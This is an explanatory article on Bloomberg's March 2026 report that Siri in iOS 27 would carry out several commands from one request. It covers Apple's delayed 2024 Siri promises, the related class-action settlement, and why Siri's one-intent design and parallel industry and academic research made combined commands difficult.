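# Bloomberg's report that Siri in iOS 27 would handle several commands in one request

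## What were Siri and its promised upgrade before March 2026?

Siri is Apple's voice assistant, built into the iPhone, iPad, Mac and most of its other devices. Users speak or type to it, and it answers questions or operates apps for them. For most of its history, it took one command at a time because it matched each request to a single category of command. On March 31, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple was testing a version that could carry out several commands from one request. By then, Apple had still not delivered a much larger upgrade of Siri that it had promised in June 2024.

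Apple bought Siri in 2010 (Klie, *Speech Is a Key Component of iPhone 4S*, 2011) and introduced it with the iPhone 4S on October 4, 2011. The phone went on sale ten days later and included Siri as a beta, an unfinished version released to the public, in English, French and German. Apple's (2011) sample requests were short, and each was for one thing. "Will I need an umbrella this weekend?" brought up a weather forecast. "Remind me to call Mom when I get home" made Siri look up "Mom" in the address book and set a reminder.

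A user can start talking to Siri by saying a wake word, a set phrase that makes the device listen for a request. The best-known one is "Hey Siri".

New versions of Siri mostly arrive with new versions of Apple's operating systems (iOS for the iPhone, iPadOS for the iPad and macOS for the Mac). Apple presents these every June at its Worldwide Developers Conference, offers betas over the summer and releases them in autumn. In 2026, according to TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026), developers got their betas on June 8, with a public beta due in July and the release around September. Smaller updates, such as iOS 26.4, a revision of iOS 26, follow during the winter and spring. Apple released iOS 18 in 2024 and then switched to naming its systems after the coming year, so iOS 26 came out in 2025 and iOS 27 in 2026.

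### Requests, commands and actions

Press coverage of Siri uses "request", "command" and "task" more or less interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what a new version can do that an old one could not. Here, a request is whatever a person says or types to the assistant at one time. A command is one thing the person wants done, and a request may contain several. An action is one operation the software performs in an app, such as sending a message or searching a photo library.

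A single command can require more than one action. One of Apple's examples from 2024 is "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia." This request contains one command, but the software has to perform at least two actions, finding the photos and then sending them.

Suppose someone says, "Set a timer for ten minutes and tell me tomorrow's weather." These commands are independent because neither uses the other's result. The software can carry them out in either order, and the timer still runs if the forecast fails to load. The main difficulty is recognizing that the sentence contains two commands and finding where the first ends.

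In the request "Get directions to the restaurant and send them to Anna," the second command depends on the first. The software has to get the directions before it can send them, and it has to carry the result of the first command over into the second. Mistakes carry over too, so if the software picks the wrong restaurant, Anna gets directions to the wrong restaurant.

An assistant can handle follow-up requests well and still be unable to handle two commands in one sentence, although the two can look similar to the user. In a follow-up, the user asks, "What's the weather tomorrow?", hears the answer, and then says, "And on Sunday?" without repeating the wake word. The software needs the first question to interpret the second, but it still gets one command at a time, and the user hears each answer before deciding what to say next.

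### What chatbots did to expectations

A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. When suitably connected to other software, it can also choose actions for that software to perform. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on such a model, and it got many people used to typing long, loosely worded messages with several commands in them. For example, a user can paste in a letter and ask for a summary, a French translation of the summary and a draft reply, and the chatbot handles these dependent commands in a single answer.

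Siri's users had learned to limit what they asked for. TidBITS' *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* describes trusting it to switch lights, set timers, make reminders and play music, "but that's about it", because so many other attempts had failed.

The comparison is a little unfair to Siri. Chatbots produce summaries, translations and drafts that the user can read before acting on them. A phone assistant that sends messages or changes the calendar is harder to build, and its mistakes have more serious consequences. Still, people used to chatbots were going to expect something similar from the assistant on their phone. Gurman reported in Bloomberg's *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags* (2026) that by early 2026 Apple was preparing a Siri for iOS 27 whose interface and functions would meet the expectations that ChatGPT-style assistants had created.

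### The promise of June 2024

Apple first announced this kind of more capable Siri on June 10, 2024, as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Siri would draw on the user's messages, mail and files. It would also take account of what was on the screen, so that someone who received a friend's new address in a text could say, "Add this address to his contact card." Apple (2024) said Siri would be able to take "hundreds of new actions in and across" its own and other companies' apps. Developers would have to use Apple's App Intents framework to define the actions their apps could take. Axios' *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (2024) described the framework as the groundwork for the more powerful Siri.

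Apple did not explicitly promise that Siri would take several commands at once. Nearly all its examples contain one command that takes several steps to carry out. For "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended," Siri must search texts and emails before playing anything. For "When is Mom's flight landing?" it must find the flight details and check them against live flight tracking. Android Authority took the announcement to mean that Siri could draw on multiple apps within a single request. In its example, which involves two apps but only one command, a user asks Siri to use a particular video app to play a video that has just arrived in a message.

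Apple also said that Siri would keep track of context from one request to the next. In a keynote example summarized by Fortune (2024), a user asks for photos of a friend in New York wearing a pink coat, and can then say "make this pop" to have Siri enhance a photo. Another item on Fortune's list came closest to dependent commands, with Siri drafting a summary of meeting notes and sending it to the user's teammates. The idea was therefore present in 2024, but Apple was promoting actions across apps, and a buyer could reasonably have formed no view of how many commands Siri would handle in one sentence.

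Buyers would have expected the features soon. Apple said that Apple Intelligence would arrive in beta that autumn, in US English, with some features following "over the course of the next year". The main text of the announcement described the cross-app actions in the future tense, but a picture caption used the present tense: "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps".

### The delays

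Apple released the first Apple Intelligence features, and Siri gained a new look, typed requests and a link to ChatGPT for questions it could not answer well itself, but it did not gain the ability to act across apps. Bloomberg reported that the original deadline for the whole set was early 2025. In March 2025, Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy told John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, that the more personal Siri would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple expected to roll it out "in the coming year". Her statement, which TidBITS reprinted, covered both the awareness of personal context and the ability to act within and across apps.

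Gruber soon became more critical. In a passage that a reader quoted in a TidBITS discussion, he argued that Apple's 2024 presentation of these features had been a concept video, not a demonstration of working software. Another reader pointed out that Amazon had also missed its target date for moving Alexa to large language models.

Apple conceded at its June 2025 conference that the upgrade was still not ready, as Liedtke reported in *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI* (2025). It would say publicly only that the new Siri would come in 2026, but according to Gurman, it had internally settled on releasing it in March 2026 with iOS 26.4.

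That date slipped as well. On February 11, 2026, Gurman reported in Bloomberg, citing anonymous people familiar with the work, that Siri did not always process queries properly or took too long in the latest tests. It also cut off users who spoke too quickly and sometimes passed questions to ChatGPT that Apple's own technology should have been able to handle. Apple was working to spread the features over later updates, possibly iOS 26.5 in May and iOS 27 in September. The company declined to comment, and Gurman cautioned that the plans might change again.

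The late features included the most advanced voice control of apps. Gurman gave the example of a user who asks Siri to find a picture, edit it and send it to someone they know, "all in a single command". In the terms above, that is a single request with three dependent commands. Seven weeks before Bloomberg's report of March 31, employees testing iOS 26.5 had already found early support for such features, but it did not work reliably in all cases.

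### Apple's explanation

Apple announced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026. That week Mike Rockwell, the executive who had taken over Siri the year before, explained to journalists why it was so late. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* reports his remarks. Rockwell said that in 2025 his team had built a first version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and added tool calling, in which a language model sends other software a structured instruction to perform an action. He said this version worked, but the team did not feel that it delivered the experience they wanted. They also had a design that called for much more extensive changes, and they chose that one and rebuilt Siri from the ground up.

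Apple's explanation is plausible and accounts for a good part of the lost time, but the company gave it only after it had a new product to show, and it makes the delay sound like a matter of high standards. Gurman's sources said the software was still slow and making mistakes in February 2026, when Siri already had what Gurman called an entirely new architecture. Both accounts can be true, since Rockwell was talking about a version from 2025 and Gurman about tests some months later. Neither shows how much of the Siri that Apple presented in June 2024 existed at the time. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) said that the rebuild was probably the right decision, but that a company with Apple's experience could arguably have known from the start what a true AI assistant would require.

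### The settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple over the delayed Siri features in federal court in California on March 19, 2025, and seven related cases joined the suit. *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026) recounts the case. The buyers alleged that Apple had heavily advertised the improved Siri, including in a video with the actor Bella Ramsey, when the features did not yet exist, and that people had bought iPhones or paid more for them as a result. Apple replied that its marketing was not misleading, because it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the outset that they would arrive over time.

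The two sides told the court in December 2025 that they had agreed in principle, and they signed the settlement on May 5, 2026. Apple would pay $250 million. The deal covers about 37 million devices bought in the United States between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. The eligible models are every iPhone 16, the iPhone 15 Pro and the iPhone 15 Pro Max. The money averages less than $7 per device, but only buyers who file a valid claim get a share, so the agreement starts from $25 per device and allows up to $95, depending on how many people claim. Claimants have to state that they expected one of the Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive it.

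The judge provisionally approved the settlement on July 17, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that this approval is not a finding or an admission of liability. The final approval hearing is scheduled for February 24, 2027, with payments due some months later, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). In November 2026, with a month left to file claims, MacRumors reported that the lawyers expected claimants to get at least $61 per iPhone.

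## What did Bloomberg report on March 31, 2026?

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that Apple was testing a way for Siri to carry out several commands from a single request. When Gurman (2026) announced the story on X, he wrote that Siri would "finally" be able to do this in iOS 27. The report gave little detail about the feature, and several of the examples that readers soon saw did not come from Bloomberg.

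### What Gurman claimed

Gurman wrote that the feature would let Siri handle several commands in one request, or "process multiple requests in a single query", as quoted in Cult of Mac's *Apple's Siri overhaul targets more natural, multistep queries*. Until then, users had to give Siri each command separately, which in Gurman's view made it "a laggard in the AI space", as quoted in Hall's *New Siri multitasking upgrade detailed in latest iOS 27 report*. The feature would bring Siri closer to newer AI assistants, according to Babu's Reuters summary, *Apple tests Siri feature that handles multiple commands at once*.

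Many headlines said that Siri would handle the commands "at once". This means that the user gives them together, not necessarily that Siri carries them out simultaneously. heise online's *Siri* took the report to mean that the assistant would work through them one after another. The user would hardly notice the difference with a timer and a weather forecast, and commands that depend on earlier ones have to run in order anyway.

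The feature was meant for iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27, all due later in 2026. Thurrott's *Apple Wants Siri to Act on Multiple Requests at Once* gave autumn as the likely release date. According to Babu, Gurman attributed the information to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. In a longer version of the story, Babu wrote that Apple would probably show the new Siri at its developer conference on June 8.

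Gurman also reported that Apple was testing a keyboard that suggests alternative words as the user types, but had not decided whether to include it in the new systems. Thurrott and heise online repeated this caveat and applied it only to the keyboard. Siri's new ability therefore looked like the firmer plan, although Apple was testing both.

### Where the examples came from

The examples are the best evidence of what kind of request Apple had in mind and whether Siri would handle commands that depend on each other or only independent ones. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once*, AppleInsider and Macworld's *Apple is working to make the next-gen Siri handle multiple commands* (2026) illustrated the news with examples that are not in Bloomberg's article.

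| Commands in one request | Where the example comes from | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Check the weather, create a calendar appointment, send a message | Bloomberg's article | Independent |
| Check the weather, make a calendar appointment, check the news | Gurman's post on X | Independent |
| Retrieve a photo, edit it, send it | Bloomberg's article | Dependent |
| Get directions, send them to someone | MacRumors | Dependent |
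| Start a 15-minute timer, give the weather | AppleInsider | Independent |
| Put a haircut in the calendar, text a spouse about being home late | Macworld | Independent |

Most coverage repeated the example of the weather, the appointment and the message. As worded, the three commands are unrelated. They could be connected if the user wanted to send someone the forecast or the appointment time, but Gurman did not say so.

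The photo example involves dependent commands, because Siri must find a photo before editing it. Gurman had used almost the same example in February, when he described the behind-schedule feature for controlling apps by voice.

The directions example seems to be MacRumors' own. The site had paraphrased Gurman's examples loosely before. In May 2024 he wrote about cropping a picture and emailing it to a friend, and MacRumors' *More Advanced AI Siri Functionality Not Coming to iOS 18 Until 2025* (2024) changed this to taking a photo and sending it in a message. The looseness mattered more in 2026 because directions were the only example MacRumors gave, so its readers would have thought mainly of dependent commands. Dedezade's *A new Siri update could have one killer feature*, in the magazine Stuff, then repeated the example and credited Bloomberg "via MacRumors". If the released Siri had failed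 to send directions, that would have been disappointing, but it would not have proved Bloomberg wrong.

In AppleInsider's example, the user asks for a 15-minute timer and then for the weather. In Macworld's slightly harder example, the user asks for a haircut appointment at 5 pm and a text telling their wife that they will be home late "that day". These commands are independent, because Siri could send the text even if the calendar failed, but Siri needs the first half of the sentence to work out which day "that day" is, and would lose that information if it simply cut the sentence in two.

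### Why the ability was "pivotal"

Gurman called the ability pivotal to two parts of the upgrade that Apple had promised in 2024, the features that draw on personal context and the deeper integration with apps. Deeper integration gives Siri many small actions, such as finding a photo, applying a filter and attaching the photo to a message. If Siri accepts only one command per request, the user in the photo example has to speak three times and wait for three responses, which many people would find slower than tapping the screen.

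Personal context has a similar problem. People who look up a friend's new address usually want to get directions to it, save it or send it to someone. An assistant that can find the address but needs a new request to act on it saves the user only the first part of the work.

"Pivotal" is still a strong word. Combining commands would make Siri's other features much more convenient, but Siri could use personal context and operate apps while taking one command at a time, as Apple presented it in 2024. Some single commands also require several actions. For example, Siri has to find the barbecue photos before it can send them to Malia. Software that can do that reliably already has much of what it needs to handle two commands when one depends on the other.

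### The "Preview" label

Gurman also reported that Apple was labelling some of the new Siri functions "Preview" internally. AppleInsider wrote that this could mean Apple would release them some time after iOS 27, or on time but as beta versions. MacRumors favored the second reading and expected Apple to use the label to tell customers that the functions were unfinished, as with some of the first Apple Intelligence features.

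The word "preview" had also appeared in February, when Gurman described a switch in internal versions of iOS 26.5 that let employees turn on a "preview" of Siri's expanded access to personal data. He thought Apple was considering warning users that the first release might be incomplete or unreliable. This suggests that the label more likely meant a beta than a late release. But the February switch was for personal data, and the coverage of the March report does not identify which functions had the label, so it is unclear whether the handling of several commands was one of them.

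In May, Gurman reported that internal versions of iOS 27 called the new Siri a "beta", with a "strong chance" that the label would remain in June's developer beta, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026). Just before the conference, he reported that Apple was still using the label and might make people join a waitlist for some functions. MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) relayed this report and added that the original Siri kept its beta label for two years after its 2011 launch. The label therefore doesn't reliably show when Apple will consider a product finished.

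### What was new since 2024

The plan was almost two years old. In late May 2024, less than two weeks before Apple announced Apple Intelligence, Gurman reported that the new Siri would at first take one command at a time and that Apple planned to let users chain commands together later. TechCentral republished that article. His examples included cropping and emailing a picture, and asking Siri to summarize a recorded meeting and text the summary to a colleague "in one request". 9to5Mac's *iOS 18* covered the plan under a heading about Siri finally handling multiple commands at once, "but not yet".

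Apple's keynote that June fits this account well. In it, a presenter who is picking up her mother at the airport asks Siri when the flight lands, then what the lunch plan is, and then, "How long will it take us to get there from the airport?" Siri can identify "there" only from the earlier exchange. But the presenter makes three requests, each with one command, and hears an answer before making the next.

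Apple described the new Siri to developers in a similar way. In *Bring your app to Siri*, Niemeyer (2024) explained that a model would predict which schema fits a request. A schema is Apple's standard description of one kind of action, such as creating a photo album. The system would then find an app that offers the action and run it. Niemeyer described one schema per request, but this was a simplified explanation for app developers and doesn't rule out that the software could have selected two. Niemeyer's closing preview of what users would be able to say also gives the commands separately: "Add this photo to the California album. Email it to Josh."

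The only item that suggests otherwise is one of the keynote features Fortune listed, in which Siri would draft a meeting summary and send it to the user's teammates. It closely resembles Gurman's example from May, but it's unclear from Fortune's short description whether the user would ask for the drafting and sending in one sentence or two.

Apple had announced most of these features in 2024, but it had not clearly announced that Siri would be able to combine commands. Gurman's sources said at the time that this ability would come later. By February 2026, he was describing it for a series of commands on a photo, each depending on the one before. The March report added that Apple was also testing requests with unrelated commands and building the ability into the three systems due in the autumn.

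Unrelated commands pose their own difficulty. When someone asks Siri to find a photo, edit it and send it, every step concerns the same photo, and each step helps the software interpret the next. The commands in a request about the weather, an appointment and a message don't help Siri interpret one another, and they may belong to three different apps.

### How people reacted

Some writers welcomed the report. Christoffel (2026), who had also written 9to5Mac's "but not yet" article in 2024, wrote the next day in *iOS 27's new Siri is coming* that the changes sounded very much worth the wait. Dedezade thought the update could finally make Siri feel less rigid, and recalled the common experience of asking Siri for two things and having it do only the first.

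Others were unimpressed because chatbots could already do this. "That this is even news shows how far behind Apple is," Macworld wrote, though it conceded that splitting a request correctly into several actions is not trivial. Cult of Mac said the feature would have been groundbreaking in 2016. AppleInsider said an improved Siri arriving in September would be more than two years late, counting from Apple's promise in June 2024.

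MacRumors' readers were harsher. The comment with the most votes imagines a user asking for a 30-minute timer and a reminder when five minutes remain. In the joke, Siri at the time sets a 35-minute timer, while the improved Siri sets the right timer but creates a reminder for January 1, 1969. The request is a fair test because the reminder depends on the timer, and an assistant can recognize both commands and still get the connection between them wrong.

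### What a report of internal testing can establish

If Gurman's sources were right, some version of the feature existed inside Apple in March 2026, and Apple intended it for iOS 27. That does not amount to a promise to customers, and Apple's two previous updates show how much can happen before a feature is released.

Gurman had repeatedly named iOS 26.4 as Apple's internal target, and at the end of January he still expected Apple to unveil the new Siri in February. The first beta of iOS 26.4 then came out without any new Siri features. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Beta Launches Without Apple Intelligence Siri Features* (2026) concluded that Apple seemed to have been aiming for that version until right before the beta. Gurman was probably right about Apple's plan, but the plan did not reliably predict the release date.

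The next update, iOS 26.5, is an even closer parallel. Employees had been testing the Siri features in it, but the beta that Apple released on March 30, the day before Bloomberg's report, had none of them, according to MacRumors' *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* (2026). Employees can test a feature in a version of iOS that then reaches the public without it.

The condition of internal software is a better guide to what will ship when a release is close. Gruber (2026) reasoned in February that features due in iOS 26.4 should already be in good shape inside Apple, and that it was hard to see how they could be ready in time if they were not. The March report came ten weeks before the conference and more than five months before iOS 27 was due, so Apple still had time to fix or postpone a feature, whatever its condition in March. MacRumors warned that some Siri functions might be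 missing from the first developer beta or not arrive until an update the following spring.

The report's credibility depended mostly on Gurman's record, which was good. Gruber, who is no admirer of Apple's handling of Siri, called Gurman's reporting on the delays a year earlier "exactly right". The many articles that followed on March 31 and April 1 added little evidence. Reuters, 9to5Mac, MacRumors and heise online all relayed Bloomberg's report without a second source for the feature, so Cult of Mac was right to call it unconfirmed.

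## Why did the older Siri take only one command at a time?

Apple built the older Siri on the assumption that each request contains one command. The software sorted the whole request into a single category, looked for the details that category needed and sent the result to one app. Apple staff have described these steps publicly, but not what happened inside Siri when someone asked for two things at once, so that part of the explanation is inferred from the design.

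### From speech to one action

*Introducing SiriKit* (Walker, Newendorp and Peterson, 2016), a talk at Apple's developer conference, describes four steps Siri takes to handle a request. First, Siri turns the audio into text. Second, it works out the intent, or category of command, such as "set timer." In the same step it fills the slots, the details the intent needs, such as the length of the timer. (Apple calls slots "parameters.") Third, it performs the action. Fourth, it replies on the screen, aloud or both.

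Their example is a payment through an imaginary app: "Send Buttercup 85 bucks on Unicorn Pay for rainbow polish." Siri places the request in the payments domain (a domain is a broad group of related intents) and recognizes the intent "send payment." It fills the slots with the app, the recipient, the amount, the currency (it takes "bucks" to mean US dollars) and the purpose. If the user knows three people called Buttercup, Siri asks which one. The app checks that the user is signed in and has enough money, then Siri asks the user to confirm before the app sends the payment.

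That sentence is fairly complicated, but it contains only one command. The design can handle many details as long as they all belong to the same intent.

Chen, Sagar and colleagues (2019) of Apple explained in *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant* how Siri arrived at the intent. The Domain Chooser, a component of Siri, assigned each request to one of more than 60 domains, such as weather, music or phone calls. A parser then labeled every word. The last step combined the domain and the labels into one intent and passed it to the software that performs actions.

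The Domain Chooser consisted of seven neural networks. Each gave every domain a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and the software combined the seven results to pick a domain. For "Call Chris," nearly all the probability should go to the phone domain, but a request with two commands would divide it. Suppose a request to set a timer and a reminder got 0.50 for timers and 0.45 for reminders. The software would pick timers, and the later steps would treat the entire sentence as a request about a timer.

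Even a single word could mislead the classifier. Chen and colleagues list "Spell volume" among its errors. The request resembles both "Increase volume," a settings command, and "Spell squawk," a dictionary command. A sentence with two full commands contains far more conflicting clues.

Other companies' assistants worked much the same way. According to the survey *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022), developers usually treat intent detection as sorting the whole sentence into one of a fixed set of categories. Amazon Science's *How Alexa knows “peanut butter” is one shopping-list item, not two* (2018) describes the typical system as allowing one intent per request and one value for each type of slot.

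The simplicity was useful because people have to label the training examples by hand. Apple trained the Domain Chooser on about 870,000 examples. Some came from what users had said to Siri, and Apple's engineers made up the rest. Training on users' requests may also have helped keep the one-command limit in place. Users who know that Siri takes one command rarely try two, so their requests would have given the classifier few examples of combined commands.

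### What happened to the second command

For example, a user might say "Set a timer for 30 minutes and remind me when 5 are left," which is close to the request in the MacRumors readers' joke. The classifier has to label the request as either a timer or a reminder. If it picks the timer, the next step looks for one length of time and finds two numbers. It might use the 30 and ignore the rest, in which case the user gets the right timer but no reminder, and may not notice until too late. It might also add the numbers, which would produce the 35-minute timer in the joke.

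If the classifier chooses reminders, Siri sets no timer. Siri then needs a subject and a time for the reminder. "When 5 are left" is not a time of day, so Siri would have to ask a question or save a reminder that makes no sense.

Besides recognizing both intents, the software would have to connect them. The second half of the sentence doesn't mention minutes or the timer, so the software has to supply both from the first half, subtract 5 from 30 and schedule an alert for 25 minutes after the timer starts. If the user pauses the timer, the alert should move too. A design that handles each command as a separate object has nowhere to record that the second command depends on the first.

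Siri sometimes detected a second command and refused the request. On a MacRumors forum, the user nfbetancur complained that Siri had started answering "you can only make one request at a time" to almost every smart-home command. Another user, Squuiid, asked a HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, for a timer of "one hour and twenty-five minutes", and Siri replied that "only one timer can be set at a time." No other timer was running, so Siri had apparently interpreted the request as two timers, one for an hour and one for 25 minutes.

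These are undated complaints from individual users, and someone else in the timer thread said that a nearly identical request had worked. But to refuse a request for containing two commands, Siri must first have classified it, rightly or wrongly, as containing two. So in some cases Siri could detect a second command but had no way to carry it out.

### Why cutting at "and" fails

Splitting a request at every "and" and processing the pieces one by one works for "Set a timer for ten minutes and tell me tomorrow's weather," but it fails for many other ordinary requests because "and" has several uses in English.

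| Request | What "and" joins | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Restart this song and turn the volume up to seven | Two commands | Two |
| Call Anna and Ben | Two people | One group call or two calls |
| Play "Ebony and Ivory" | Words in a song title | One |
| Set a timer for one hour and twenty-five minutes | Parts of one length of time | One |
| Set the timer for five and ten minutes | Two lengths of time | Two |
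| Add apples, peanut butter and jelly to my list | Items on a list | One |

Splitting "Call Anna and Ben" at "and" produces "Call Anna" and "Ben," which is not a command. Splitting the song request makes Siri look for a song called "Ebony." The mistake can be more serious in a message. In "Text Dad I'm at the station and call me when you're free," everything after "Dad" is probably the text. A simple splitter would send only the first half of it and treat the rest as a command.

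The two timer requests in the table have almost the same structure, but a person immediately understands that one is for a single timer and the other for two. This is because "one hour and twenty-five minutes" is a normal way to express a duration, while "five and ten minutes" is not.

Lists are also difficult because speech recognition often produces text without punctuation. The software may receive "add apples peanut butter and jelly to my list" and have to work out where each item ends. Amazon's researchers trained a neural network to mark every word as the beginning of an item, the inside of one or neither. They made the training examples, such as "five and ten minutes", by replacing one item in a real request with several. Their system was 26% more accurate than a general-purpose parser, but Amazon Science reported that accuracy fell as the number of items rose from two to three and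 then to four or more.

People also leave out words they would otherwise repeat. "What's the weather like in New York and in Austin?" contains two questions, but the second is only "in Austin," so the software has to restore the missing "what's the weather like." Google said at its 2018 developer conference that this was a hard problem and that its solution involved a technique called coordination reduction, 9to5Google reported.

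Researchers at Apple and Amazon both concluded that the flat list of slots was part of the problem. *The Alexa Meaning Representation Language* (Kollar, Berry and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Play hunger games and turn the lights down to 3," which needs two intents. It replaces the list with a graph, a network of linked items, in which an "and" node can connect two complete commands or just two objects. The graph can also show that one thing is mentioned twice. In "Find the highest-rated toaster and show me its reviews," "its" refers to the toaster, so the second command can use the result of the first.

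Aas, Abdelsalam and colleagues at Apple described a similar design in *Intelligent Assistant Language Understanding On Device* (2023). They wrote that flat slots make it "clumsy or impossible" to handle several intents in one sentence and can rule out requests like "turn the volume up and resume the music." Their system instead produced a tree, with actions at the top and details branching off below. It used a special marker to keep the second name from overwriting the first in requests such as "Send a message to Eugene and Mark."

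The richer structure led to fewer mistakes in the researchers' test. On a set of about 27,000 conversations, the system predicted the full tree correctly 62.2% of the time, compared with 53.5% when they trained it on a flattened version of the same data.

By 2023 Apple had published a design that could represent two commands, although Aas and colleagues do not say which parts of it Apple put into Siri. If Apple did use the design, a later step must have held the feature back. A likely candidate is the exchange between Siri and the apps. In the version Apple presented in 2016, each intent had its own questions, confirmation and reply. With two commands, Siri might have to ask which Anna the user means, confirm a payment to someone else and then report that one command worked and the other failed.

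### Ways around the limit

Apple eased the limit over the years but did not remove it. With iOS 17 in 2023, users could give several commands in succession after activating Siri once, according to Apple's *iOS 17 makes iPhone more personal and intuitive* (2023). In 9to5Mac's example, a user has Siri text a friend and then, without repeating the wake word, asks for a reminder to water the plants. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, called these "back-to-back commands," as quoted in AppleInsider's *How to use back-to-back commands with Siri in iOS 17*.

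The phrase refers to follow-up requests with one command each, though it sounds similar to what Bloomberg reported in 2026. Siri didn't have to work out where one command ended and the next began, because the user stopped after each one and then started again.

In 2024 Apple also said that Siri could keep track of context between requests. A one-command design can do this too. Aas and colleagues describe a component that rewrites a follow-up so that it makes sense alone. If a user asks how old Barack Obama is and then says, "What about his wife?", the component turns the second question into "How old is Barack Obama's wife?" The rest of the software then handles an ordinary request with one intent and doesn't need the earlier conversation.

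The blogger behind Pixel Envy tested the 2024 version of Siri in iOS 18.1 and barely noticed the improvement. When told to "stop the timer," Siri asked which one and listed the only running timer alongside two that had already stopped. The blogger wrote that Siri was still "a fairly standard command-and-control system" underneath.

Apple's Shortcuts app came closer to a solution. It lets a user put several actions in order, name the sequence and start it by saying the name. A shortcut called "Heading home" could text the user's partner, start directions and play a podcast. The actions can also depend on each other.

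This works because it avoids the language problem. According to Apple's design guidelines for Siri, when a person speaks the exact phrase for a shortcut, Siri recognizes it without further analysis. The user has already split the task into steps and ordered them manually. Shortcuts therefore suit routines, but they don't help someone who wants, just once, to add a haircut to the calendar and text their wife.

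Siri took one command at a time for most requests, but not all. Hueblog's *Control multiple lamps and rooms with one Siri command* (December 2020) reported that Siri had begun to accept "switch on the light in the living room and in the kitchen." Users could name two rooms or two lamps, but could not mix a room with a lamp, turn one room on and another off, or use "and" more than once.

Most of these restrictions fit the old design. Turning on the lights in two rooms takes one intent, "switch on," and a slot with two values, while turning the lights on in one room and off in another takes two intents. Apple seems to have let the slot hold multiple values for smart-home commands and changed nothing else. By a strict definition, the request to light two rooms might not count as two commands, though the distinction matters little to users.

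### How Google and Amazon handled it

Google offered support for several commands in one request eight years before Bloomberg's report. In *The future of the Google Assistant*, Huffman (2018) announced the feature, called Multiple Actions, on May 8, 2018, when it was already starting to reach users. His example was a question about the weather in New York and in Austin. On June 11, Google said that its Google Home speakers could take up to three queries at a time.

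The commands in a single Google Home request did not have to be about the same subject. The tester for *Google Home Now Allows Multiple Queries* (2018) set a timer and asked for the population of Tokyo in one request, and got both. In *Google Home Can Now Handle 3 Voice Commands at Once*, Price (2018) described asking for the weather, the news and some music, and getting them in that order. In 2026, Gurman illustrated Siri's new ability with a similar request.

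The feature officially worked only in the United States at first, though some people got it to work in Britain and Germany. Droid Life warned that each command had to be complete, so "turn on the lights in the living room and in the bedroom" would fail. But Google's weather example leaves out words in the same way, and Google's help page later listed a nearly identical lighting request as one that works. Either Google improved the feature, or the feature could handle shortened questions before it could handle shortened smart-home commands.

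Google's help page describes a more limited feature than the launch did, with support for two queries instead of three, joined by "and," and only in US English. Users could not include one of their own shortcuts in a combined request, but they could create a shortcut for the whole combination. Google had shown that an assistant could take several commands without a large language model, at least when the commands were short, clearly joined and mostly independent.

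Amazon's Alexa is a less clear case. Its Follow-Up Mode let users give two commands after one wake word, but they had to pause between the commands and could not combine them in one complex sentence, according to Android Authority's *You can now make two requests back-to-back using Alexa*. Siri gained a similar ability in 2023.

In 2018 Amazon also presented "multistep requests in one shot," but its example, adding bananas, peanut butter and paper towels to a shopping list, was one command with three items. Kollar and colleagues had a format for combining music and light commands, and they reported that software could produce the correct graph for 78% of requests. This research result doesn't show how often such requests worked in people's homes.

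When Amazon demonstrated a planned Alexa feature for booking a night out, The Spoon still described Alexa as normally "a mono-tasking machine". In the demonstration, a user would buy movie tickets, and Alexa would then offer to reserve a table nearby and call an Uber. The feature links several commands in a conversation, with Alexa suggesting the next one, rather than accepting them all in one request.

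### Research on several intents in one sentence

Researchers outside the companies treated the problem as a labeling task, in which the software has to list every intent in a sentence and attach each detail to the right one. They needed test sentences with several intents, but few were public.

In *AGIF* (2020), Qin, Xu and colleagues made their own datasets, MixATIS and MixSNIPS, by joining existing sentences with words such as "and." MixATIS uses questions about air travel from a collection published in 1990. MixSNIPS uses requests to Snips, a voice assistant. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) describes its design, which followed the familiar order of text, one intent, then slots. In both datasets, 30% of the sentences have one intent, 50% have two and 20% have three. MixATIS has 20,000 sentences and MixSNIPS has 50,000.

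Their system scores each intent separately, so the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, and it accepts every intent that scores above 0.5. If five possible intents score 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, it finds three intents in the sentence. Timers and reminders therefore no longer compete. The system then interprets each word mainly by the intent it belongs to, so it doesn't mistake a song title for a place when someone asks for a song and a forecast.

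The best measure of success is the share of sentences in which the software gets every intent and every slot right. Qin and colleagues reached 44.5% on MixATIS and 76.4% on MixSNIPS. Their scores for individual slots were higher, at about 88 and 95 out of 100, because a single error makes the whole sentence count as wrong. A system that gets each of eight details right 95% of the time, independently, gets all eight right only about 66% of the time.

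A much cruder method did nearly as well. It treats each combination, such as "play music plus get weather," as another category for an ordinary single-choice classifier. With an older model, it scored 42.8% and 75.5%. This is practical when there are few intents, but Siri had more than 60 domains, each of which could contain several intents. Sixty domains alone make 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 sets of three, and Apple would have needed training examples for every combination it wanted to support.

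Qin and colleagues justified their work partly with an earlier finding that 52% of the examples in an internal Amazon dataset had more than one intent. The share was probably lower in what people actually said to Alexa, because Alexa seldom accepted several commands at once back then.

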